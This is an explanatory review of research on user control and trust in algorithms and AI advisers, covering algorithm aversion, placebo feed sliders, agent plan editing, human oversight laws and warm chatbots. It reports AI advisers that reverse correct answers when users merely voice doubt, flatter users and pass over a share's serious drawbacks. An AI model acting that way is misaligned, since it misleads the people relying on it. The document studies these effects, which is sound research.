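People may like having control but be unwilling to give up much for it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this in three experiments where people chose between an algorithm and a human expert. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the samples described in the article add up to 631.

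Each adviser either acted without asking or let the participant approve or reject its decision. Each also promised a better or worse result: an expected return of 21% or 3% for investments, and a match with 95% or 75% accuracy for a dating service. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered the better result or gave the participant the final say.

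| Experiment | Better result | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| Investment of £1 in real money | 2.04 | not significant |
| Imaginary dating service | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Control mattered a great deal for dating but little for investments. Schaap and colleagues suggest that people care more about control when it is less clear what counts as a good result and when the decision relates to their identity. A 21% return is better than a 3% return, but someone might reasonably doubt that a dating service can measure how good a match is.

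The size of the gaps could also explain much of the difference. A return seven times as large is a strong reason to give up control, and the dating service offered nothing comparable. People in the real-money experiment were investing £1 that the researchers had just given them, so they had little to protect by keeping a veto. Approving or rejecting a decision is also a different kind of control from adjusting a forecast. These results don't contradict the test-score experiments, because people who wanted control in those experiments could rely on themselves. Here, neither option let participants make the investment decision or pick the date on their own.

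### When does more use mean better decisions?

Adjustable algorithms have two effects on accuracy. More people use the algorithm, which helps if it is better than they are. They also change its output, which often makes it worse. The average error of a whole group is:

expected error = (share using the model × model's error after adjustment) + (share relying on themselves × human error)

Suppose that people who rely on themselves are off by 22 percentiles on average, and that the model is off by 17.5. Changes by users add 0.5 to the model's error, making it 18. If 32% of people use the fixed model and 76% use the adjustable one, as in the laboratory experiment, the results are:

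- **Fixed:** 0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 22 = 20.6
- **Adjustable:** 0.76 × 18 + 0.24 × 22 = 19.0

The changes make the model slightly worse, but the group does better because far more people use it. Now suppose that the model is off by 27 percentiles and everything else stays the same:

- **Fixed:** 0.32 × 27 + 0.68 × 22 = 23.6
- **Adjustable:** 0.76 × 27.5 + 0.24 × 22 = 26.2

Letting people adjust the model's output now increases the group's error, almost entirely because people use the model more. With these figures for uptake and adjustment, adjustability reduces the group's error only if the model is at least 0.9 percentiles more accurate than the people using it.

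The benefit also depends on how much uptake rises. In the online experiment, uptake rose from 47% to about 70%. At those rates, the error with the better model falls only from 19.9 to 19.2.

The second calculation assumes that people would choose a bad model as readily as a good one. They might not if they knew its error, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to much less accurate algorithms. Outside an experiment, though, users may not know reliably how accurate an algorithm is. In the test-score, bicycle and share-price experiments, people who used the model generally did better than people who relied on themselves, so extra use was likely to help. The experiments are good evidence that control can reduce underreliance on a superior algorithm, but they don't show whether control would increase overreliance on an inferior one.

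Adjustments can also improve a forecast, especially when users have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop manager may know about a street festival that is missing from the sales data. In the bicycle experiment, 68 people made smaller errors than the model, and all but one had access to its predictions. Some were probably lucky, since each person made only 20 predictions.

Sele and Chugunova measured how much accuracy people lost by adjusting estimates. Their model and their human advisers were equally accurate, so choosing the model more often brought no benefit. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to accept the estimates and 18.0 when they could change them.

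People also made the wrong changes. A human supervisor is supposed to correct bad estimates and leave good ones alone, but participants changed only 60% of the worst quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, compared with 64% of the others. When they did make a change, they moved the worst estimates by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

They had little chance of telling which estimates were far off. They got no feedback during the task and saw only the nine facts that the model had already used, so they could not have known if a student with an unpromising profile did brilliantly on the test. A supervisor with other information, such as a teacher who knew the student, might have caught more of the large errors. Even so, people who could adjust the estimates were more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among those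 who could not.

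## How much real influence do users get from controls, settings and follow-up requests?

In the forecasting experiments, people could see the algorithm's number and replace it with their own, so they knew exactly what their control did. Users of everyday products seldom know this. Someone who taps "Not interested in this post" can't see how the platform would otherwise have ranked later posts. A control can therefore make people feel they have influence without giving them much.

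### How recommender controls change a ranking

Most recommender systems predict a score for each item and show the highest-scoring items first. Users can affect the ranking in several ways.

| Control | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Giving a film two stars | The system's record of the user's taste, and through it the scores of many other films |
| Slider | "More popular" | The weight of one feature in every item's score |
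| Critiquing | "Like this, but cheaper" | The set of candidates, which shrinks to similar items at a lower price |
| Plain-language request | "Something funny my parents would like" | Whatever filters, weights or search terms a language model derives from the request |

Suppose a film service uses this formula, where popularity runs from 0 to 1 and a slider sets the weight *w*:

score = predicted rating + *w* × popularity

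When *w* is 0, an obscure film with a predicted rating of 4.2 and a popularity of 0.2 ranks above a hit with a predicted rating of 4.0 and a popularity of 0.9. Raising *w* to 0.5 puts the hit ahead, by 4.45 to 4.30. The user can predict the direction of this change. The effect of a single rating is harder to foresee, because the system combines it with all its other data about the user. After a critique asking for cheaper items, the user can easily check whether the new ones cost less. With a plain-language request, the user may get a list of funny films and never learn whether "my parents" affected it.

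In 2012, Knijnenburg and colleagues had 267 people use a music recommender that drew on their Facebook friends' tastes. Control over the recommendations increased their satisfaction. Harper and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2015, when they let users of a film site ask for more popular or more recent films. Users preferred different settings, which suggests that the control met a real need. But people may also like a list better just because they adjusted it, and to separate the two effects, researchers need to test a control that doesn't change the list.

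### A slider that did nothing

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study a slider labelled "Popularity", which was meant to let people adjust which Twitter posts they saw. The slider worked for some participants and selected posts at random for others. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with no slider. In an interview with UC San Diego, Vaccaro compared the settings to the "close door" button in an elevator, which people press without knowing if it does anything.

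Participants easily explained how unexpected posts still fitted the setting. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often took responsibility, whether the controls were real or fake. Vaccaro and colleagues also looked at how people managed their own feeds outside the experiment. Using the existing controls had little effect on satisfaction, and people often resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

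The fake slider may have had a real use, since participants saw only ten posts at a time and could move it to see more. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, removed this advantage by letting people scroll through as many posts as they liked. They gave 762 American adults 60 seconds with a Twitter feed. Some had no setting. Others had a slider that sorted conversations into seven bands by number of likes, a fake slider that sorted them into seven random groups, or a button that only swapped the first two conversations.

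This time the placebo effect almost disappeared. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments restored other features of the original study, including a sample of regular Twitter users and an unexplained slider, but again found little effect.

Only about 30% of the people who had a setting in the main experiment used it. Those who used either slider, real or fake, were probably slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Neither the swap button nor a randomly ordered feed made a noticeable difference, so the pleasure of clicking and the novelty of random posts are unlikely to explain the effect. Hsu and colleagues favour the explanation that people who expect the slider to improve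 the feed use it and then see an improvement.

However, they did not measure expectations, and participants chose whether to touch the slider, so those who did may already have been inclined to feel in control. Similarly, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments on choices that could not affect the outcome, such as picking one's own lottery numbers, and found that choosing rarely gave people an illusion of control. When it seemed to, the choice reflected what some of them already believed.

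A fake control probably adds little to satisfaction when people can easily use the product without it. But the working slider did not satisfy people noticeably more than the fake one in either study, so satisfaction is a poor way to tell whether a control works.

### What this means for trust

Users can be satisfied with a system without trusting it, and neither slider experiment measured whether people believed the posts they read. The self-blame in the 2018 study is more relevant to trust. A bad result normally gives users a reason to trust a system less, but users who think they chose the wrong setting may trust it as much as before. Someone who has moved a fake slider to "popular" could also mistake a random set of opinions for the views of the majority.

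Feeling in control can also affect what people reveal. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with finer control over their personal information chose to share more of it. Facebook let users limit sharing to friends but still passed their data to outside apps those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. Users can rarely detect such gaps because platforms seldom document exactly what their settings do or provide an easy way to check.

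Offering control can make people more critical. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts from a fictional platform but offered only half the participants a filter. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it. The researchers think the filter raised expectations, which made people scrutinise the posts more.

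Hsu and colleagues used expectations to explain higher satisfaction, while Alqabandi and colleagues used them to explain harsher ratings. Both may be right, because some requests are easier to check than others. A person who has asked for no toxic posts can point to one that should not be there, but it is hard to tell whether a post is popular enough to match a slider setting.

Not every kind of control raises trust. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that letting users appeal a platform's moderation decisions did not make the system seem fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, even though users had called for human review. Researchers at Princeton are now studying a more extensive form of control with a tool that lets people build their own feeds from scratch, which Schwarz (2026) describes in *What happens when social media users take back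 control?*

### Setting a chatbot's personality

Users can often choose a chatbot's personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Each person had three conversations with it, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They set all eight sliders at the start and could change one after each exchange. With every message, the software added the current settings to the language model's instructions.

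Average trust was 3.57 out of 5 before the conversations and 3.85 afterwards, but the first score measured people's trust in AI in general and the second measured their trust in this particular chatbot. The difference therefore doesn't show that control builds trust. Everyone had sliders, so a chatbot without them might have scored just as well. The participants had also just spent about an hour using a capable model on problems that suited it, which may have raised their trust.

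The sliders had a real effect, but a quarter of the participants reported that moving them had little impact. Others noticed clear changes, such as a shift from "borderline rude" to "respectful" when they raised the decency setting. One participant found it hard to imagine how all the settings would combine, and several wanted ready-made personalities to start from.

Even when they work perfectly, the study's eight sliders control the chatbot's manner, and none controls the accuracy of its advice. If choosing a personality does raise trust, the increase isn't evidence for or against following that advice. The study can't show whether people would follow it too readily, because none of the conversations had a correct answer.

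### Editing an agent's plan

Users have more at stake with an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as booking a flight or moving money. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two ways to involve users. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The 248 participants worked on six tasks, including repaying a credit card debt and changing an alarm. Three of the agent's original plans were correct and three were flawed.

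Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could supervise its execution by approving each action, commenting on it so that the agent tried again, or specifying a different action. Others could do both or neither. These controls gave participants real influence, since changing a step led to a different action.

Involvement helped users repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the AI agent's performance. However, it also took considerable mental effort and lowered users' confidence in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

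The researchers had expected people who worked on a plan to become more critical of it, as programmers do when they look for bugs. They therefore asked participants whether they trusted each plan and each execution to give a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted one that was not fully correct, and an equivalent rule applied to executions. Three of the six original plans were fully correct, so someone who trusted all six would have been calibrated on three.

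Involving users did not improve the calibration of their trust. This is surprising because an edit can raise the calibration score without improving the user's judgment. For example, if a user who trusts everything repairs a flawed plan, their trust in it becomes correct. He and colleagues suggest that the agent's plans looked plausible enough to mislead people even when they were wrong.

Today's agents are far more capable than the one in this experiment, so a user who checks every step will find fewer mistakes. That reduces the need for supervision, but it may also make the remaining mistakes harder to notice. The participants had no real money or appointments at risk, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

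### When does a follow-up question test an answer?

The simplest way for users to control a conversation is to reply. When they ask for a shorter answer or a different tone, they can see the effect. The effect of asking "Are you sure?" is harder to interpret, because the question reveals doubt, and a model whose training encouraged agreement may change its answer just because the user seems doubtful.

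A follow-up question tests an answer only if the chatbot responds differently when its first answer was wrong than when it was right. For example, two chatbots might each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user might always ask "Are you sure?" and accept the second answer.

| | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Accuracy after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable chatbot | 30% | 30% | 62% |
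| Discerning chatbot | 5% | 60% | 88% |

The agreeable chatbot reverses right and wrong answers equally often, so the user learns nothing from whether it reverses an answer. Either way, the original answer is still 80% likely to be right. A user who accepts every reversal changes many of the answers but ends up worse off than if they had never asked. With the discerning chatbot, asking the same question catches most of the errors.

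Users don't usually know which kind of chatbot they have, so asking for something they can check, such as a source they can open or a calculation they can redo, is safer. They can also start a new conversation and ask the question without hinting at the answer they expect. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the same model can make the same mistake twice. Asking the chatbot to explain itself may not help much, as the comparison of a conversational assistant with a dashboard showed.

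### Can human oversight legitimise a bad system?

Governments give officials similar control when they use algorithms to help decide who receives benefits or stays in jail. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to disagree, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

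Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but when they do, they frequently detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and they are often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. The forecasters who tended to change the wrong estimates are a milder example of the same problem.

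The second flaw is that when officials can't correct an algorithm's errors, their presence makes the system look safe without making it safer. It also shifts blame from the people who bought or built the system to the people who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

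Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only support decisions judges would have made anyway. He adds that a score meant to improve decisions has to change some of them, which makes its errors matter.

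Oversight of an algorithm is better judged by whether overrides make decisions more accurate than by how often they happen. Some regulators treat frequent disagreement as a sign that oversight is real, but an official who overrides at random would also disagree often, and one who checks every case may find few errors to override. Overrides sometimes improve accuracy. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The users who repaired an agent's flawed plans are another example.

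These cases partly answer Green because they show that people with real control can correct a system. The agent's users could compare a plan with their assigned task and a list of the available actions. The child welfare staff may have known things about a family that the score left out. The forecasters had neither advantage. To catch errors reliably, people probably need independent information as well as the authority to say no.

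Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval. The proposal would not abandon human oversight or ban all government algorithms.

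## Do people follow a warm or humanlike adviser when it is wrong?

A friendly manner does harm only if it leads people to follow bad advice, which researchers can observe only if they know which advice is wrong. Most experiments on names, faces and tone used casual chat or decisions with no correct answer. The study of a panel of AI advisers with faces did use questions with correct answers, and the advisers' humanlike features did not measurably change how often people accepted bad advice, though some evidence suggests that a warm writing style does affect this.

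### A chatbot that was right half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six four-option factual questions. One was which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, displayed its answer beside each question. It gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones. On the mirror question, some people saw "bottlenose dolphins" (right) and others saw "Asian elephants" (wrong). Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

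Each participant had either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones. They contained the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

The table shows odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients. A ratio of 2 means the odds double, which would turn a 50% chance into 67%. For trust and difficulty, the ratios compare people one standard deviation apart.

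| | Chatbot right: person chose its answer | Chatbot wrong: person chose its answer | Chatbot wrong: person chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm rather than neutral chatbot | 1.9 (p = .057) | 2.1 (p = .030) | 0.75 (p = .347) |
| More trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Stronger belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

All the results for trust and difficulty were statistically significant. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and over all six questions the two effects cancelled out. But participants rated their trust only at the end, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task went. Someone who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have reported less trust as a result.

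Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's wrong answer, but it did not significantly reduce their chance of choosing the right one. Both results can be true because each question had two other wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still be wrong. Suppose that 100 people see a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot. Fifty accept it, 30 choose the right answer and 20 choose one of the other wrong options. If a warm tone persuades ten of those 20 to accept the chatbot's answer, overreliance rises from 50% to 60%, but accuracy stays at 30% because those ten would have been wrong anyway.

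The experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of a right answer runs from a fall of about 58% to a rise of about 35%, so the data are compatible with either a serious loss of accuracy or no loss.

Yazan and colleagues think that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when they are uncertain, for instance when other sources contradict it. But the estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right, although that result narrowly missed significance. A simpler interpretation is that people agree with a warm chatbot somewhat more often whether it is right or wrong. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement in general, but the effect across all six questions was not significant either (p = .077). The evidence that warmth increases overreliance therefore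 rests heavily on one result, which needs to be replicated.

Access to the web did not prevent overreliance. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Those who opened more pages were no more accurate. But the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A person who checked could therefore easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Checking would probably help more with less contested facts.

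### The extraverted financial adviser

An adviser's manner can also change the substance of its advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared an extraverted AI adviser with a conscientious one, both built on a small open model from Meta. The analysis covered 31 people, who each used both versions. They played investors described in a short text, such as someone who wanted regular dividends from well-established companies. The adviser interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them, one at a time.

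Participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's ranking for the same investor. A score of 1 means the two rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means they were in opposite order.

| | Extraverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
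| Emotional trust (out of 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Trust in competence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |

There is limited evidence for Takayanagi and colleagues' conclusion that people trusted the extraverted adviser more despite its worse guidance. In the full sample, only the difference in willingness to use the adviser was significant. Emotional trust was significantly higher for the extraverted adviser (5.24 against 4.71) only among people whose preferences both versions had understood reasonably well. The paper does not report the difference in ranking quality as significant, and with 31 people ranking four shares each, it could easily be due to chance.

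The conversations suggest why the guidance might really have been worse. The extraverted adviser used more positive language, dwelt on each share's strengths and passed over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one was more balanced. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a cheerful tone from the effect of leaving out bad news. Real products may well combine the two, since telling a model to be upbeat can affect which facts it mentions, and training a model to be warm may make it less accurate.

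A second comparison, with 29 other people, is stronger evidence that users can't tell good advice from bad. One adviser used what it learned in the interview and the other ignored it. When the interview had gone well, people's rankings matched the expert's much better with the personalised adviser (0.48) than with the other (0.11). Yet they rated the two almost equally for competence, at 5.86 and 5.81 out of 7.

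When the interview had gone badly, rankings made with the personalised adviser had a weak negative correlation with the expert's (−0.23). The researchers infer that the adviser steered people towards unsuitable shares. But some participants had confused basic concepts, such as growth and value shares, which could alone have caused both the poor interviews and the poor rankings.

### Do people say they would accept errors for a humanlike chatbot?

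Some users say they would follow a warm or humanlike adviser even when it is wrong. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans about using ChatGPT and Google to search for information. Of these, 113 used both every day, and the other 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. The figures are average agreement on a five-point scale.

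| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has humanlike qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, despite incorrect information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite incorrect information | 3.54 | 2.38 |

Heavy users of ChatGPT trusted it more, saw it as more human and were more willing to accept errors. The survey can't show whether people use ChatGPT often because they trust it or trust it because daily use has gone well. Heavy users were also just as willing to accept errors in return for ease of use as in return for human-likeness.

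The statements about errors are also hard to interpret. Someone who agrees may mean that they accept occasional mistakes because the tool is convenient, which can be sensible if they check anything important. Agreeing in a survey to tolerate unspecified errors is very different from acting on a particular wrong answer.

### How many people act on personal advice from AI?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, ran a trial to see whether people follow an AI's advice after the conversation ends (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks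 later, the researchers asked both groups whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

About 76% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People followed advice with serious consequences about as readily as trivial advice, and more than 60% followed it even at the higher levels of risk. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

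The advice did not make people measurably happier than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater gains in well-being than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

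These figures show high reliance, but not necessarily overreliance. The trial had no right answers to judge the advice against, and little of the advice was dangerous. An automatic filter blocked harmful messages before participants saw them. The researchers later reviewed the blocked messages and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Advice can also be poor without being harmful, and Luettgau and colleagues did not test for that.

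Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated. When researchers measure choices directly, AI advice can turn out to have no effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. They decided alone or after talking with either ChatGPT or another person. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. Most people probably have firmer views on how generous to be than on how to treat back pain or approach a difficult manager.

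### When people notice bad advice

People tend to trust a chatbot's advice less when it is wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five. Participants rated their trust in the inaccurate advice about 2 points lower on a seven-point scale, a much larger difference than any researchers have produced by giving a chatbot a name or having it use an emoji.

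Despite the average fall of 2 points, between 11% and 36% of participants judged each piece of inaccurate advice to be accurate. The chatbot misled the most participants when it attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and the fewest when it said that heartburn is never dangerous.

The study has several weaknesses as a test of everyday judgment. Participants read about imaginary patients and had nothing at stake. They all saw the conversations in the same order, so they may have grown more suspicious as they went on. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician. They varied whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative, which made little difference, but did not vary its warmth.

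In *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues found a similar pattern for moral advice. They varied how well an AI justified its advice, and people seldom adopted advice with bad justifications.

Prior knowledge may explain why people resist some wrong answers and accept others, since most adults know something about heartburn but few know which animal first passed the mirror test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among American psychology students. The students answered 30 questions, mainly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false.

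The first conversation was always about a question the student felt sure of. When the adviser disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time if its answer was true and 57% of the time if it was false. In the last conversation, about a question the student had been unsure of, false answers were as persuasive as true ones. A later experiment did not find this difference between true and false answers in the first conversation, but did find one over the first four conversations combined. The students were also often confidently wrong, so confidence is an imperfect measure of knowledge.

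Flattery was the adviser's tactic most closely associated with success. In the UK trial, too, people were more likely to report following advice when the model had flattered them. These are correlations from exploratory analyses, and a model may flatter people more when they are already receptive. Still, they suggest that researchers should test praise for the user separately from general friendliness.

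### Rejecting right answers

Distrust can also lead people to wrong answers. In the six-question experiment, the belief that a question was too hard for the chatbot predicted people's choices more strongly than warmth or trust did. People who held this belief more strongly were much less likely to accept the chatbot's answer. That protected them when the chatbot was wrong, but when it was right, their odds of choosing the correct answer were about a fifth as high. Across all the questions, the belief slightly reduced accuracy.

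That was with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, so suspicion was about as useful as it is ever likely to be. With a more accurate chatbot, the same suspicion would lead people to reject far more right answers than wrong ones.

The order of events is uncertain here too, because participants rated the difficulty after answering each question. Someone who had rejected the chatbot's answer because of a web page might then have decided that the question was hard for the chatbot.

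The participants' own explanations include clearer cases of blanket distrust. When asked how they decided whether to believe the chatbot, 31 people wrote that they distrusted chatbots by default, while 19 trusted them by default. Some people checked web pages for every question and preferred the pages whenever the chatbot disagreed with them. One participant thought the chatbots had been "mostly wrong", although the chatbot in the experiment gave as many right answers as wrong ones.

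Underreliance may be more serious in medicine. In the study by Denecke and Gabarron, one of the accurate answers told a user with chest pain that it could be a heart attack and that they should call emergency services immediately. Fourteen of the 115 participants disagreed that this was accurate. For accurate advice about a feverish child, the figure was 34. Some of these people may have wanted to see a doctor anyway, in which case rejecting the chatbot's advice would do them little harm.

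If warmth makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, it could reduce underreliance. The six-question experiment offers tentative support for this, since people tended to accept more right answers from the warm chatbot. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm of accepting more wrong answers depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

### What planted errors can and can't show

The researchers deliberately made the chatbot in the six-question experiment wrong half the time. They had planned to use questions that earlier language models had failed, but current models answered most of them correctly. So they wrote five of the six questions themselves and sampled the model until they had both a right and a wrong answer to each question.

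There is a good reason to plant errors. Between them, the 199 participants saw 597 wrong answers. If the chatbot had been right 98% of the time, they would have seen about 24, far too few to compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one. But such an experiment measures how people respond to a wrong answer and says nothing about how often they will meet one. The harm from bad advice depends on both:

expected harm = number of answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers followed × average cost of following one

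Suppose people accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and a warm tone raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Over 1,000 answers, warmth would have the following effects.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Extra wrong answers accepted | Extra right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 5 | 95 |

People respond to warmth in the same way in both rows, but the more accurate chatbot produces only a tenth as many extra mistakes and nearly twice as many extra right answers. An estimate of harm based directly on an experiment with 50% errors would therefore be much too high for a chatbot that is usually right. Even with the more accurate chatbot, warmth could do more harm than good. The five extra mistakes outweigh the 95 gains if following a wrong answer is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could easily be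 true of a question about the dose of a medicine.

The share of wrong answers that people follow may also change with the adviser's error rate, because users learn from experience. Jones and colleagues tested this by making their adviser right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student. When students never learned the correct answers, the adviser's record made no difference: it persuaded them 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, it persuaded them 95%, 80% and 61% of the time.

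If people get no feedback, how they respond to planted errors in an experiment may be a fair guide to how they would respond to rare errors. If they do get feedback, an experiment with many errors could make them look more careful than they would be with a reliable chatbot. Among students who received feedback, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 96% to accept a false answer, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 71%. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, and the adviser was trying to persuade them, which an ordinary chatbot usually doesn't do.

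Whether people follow wrong advice also depends on the kind of error. Researchers can plant a mistake that most adults would spot, or a common misconception. As models improve, the remaining errors are likely to be on difficult questions, which users know least about and find hardest to check. People may then see fewer wrong answers but follow a larger share of them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to count mistakes in real conversations, then test how people respond when an adviser makes those same mistakes in a warm or a neutral tone.

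## What happens to trust after the adviser makes a mistake?

Predictions conflict about how users react when a humanlike adviser makes a mistake. One is that human-likeness limits the loss of trust, because people expect people to err. The other is that a name and a face raise expectations, so a mistake disappoints users more. Both predictions have some experimental support.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

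The first prediction builds on evidence that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people used eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Before choosing, some made 15 practice forecasts, some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, some did both and some did neither. Those who made practice forecasts or saw the model's also learned how each student had actually done. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten more students or on the model's.

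People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster. Among those who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model was off by 23.1 percentiles on average and the participants by 26.7. Across the five experiments, the model forecast more accurately for 83% of the people who saw both sets, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

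The table shows how confident people in the first experiment were in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Practice forecasts seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants' confidence in the model clearly fell after they saw its mistakes, but their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own, larger mistakes. They gave these ratings after choosing, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

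Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In a later experiment with 1,036 people, the task was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. People with no practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got only six. Choosing human estimates instead was still a mistake, because human errors in this task were almost twice as large as the model's. Even among people who expected the model to be exactly right more often than themselves, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

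The pattern was the same when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people become more tolerant of an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. But these experiments compared a model with a human, so they can't show whether people would forgive a more humanlike model as readily as they would a person.

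### Do humanlike advisers lose trust more slowly?

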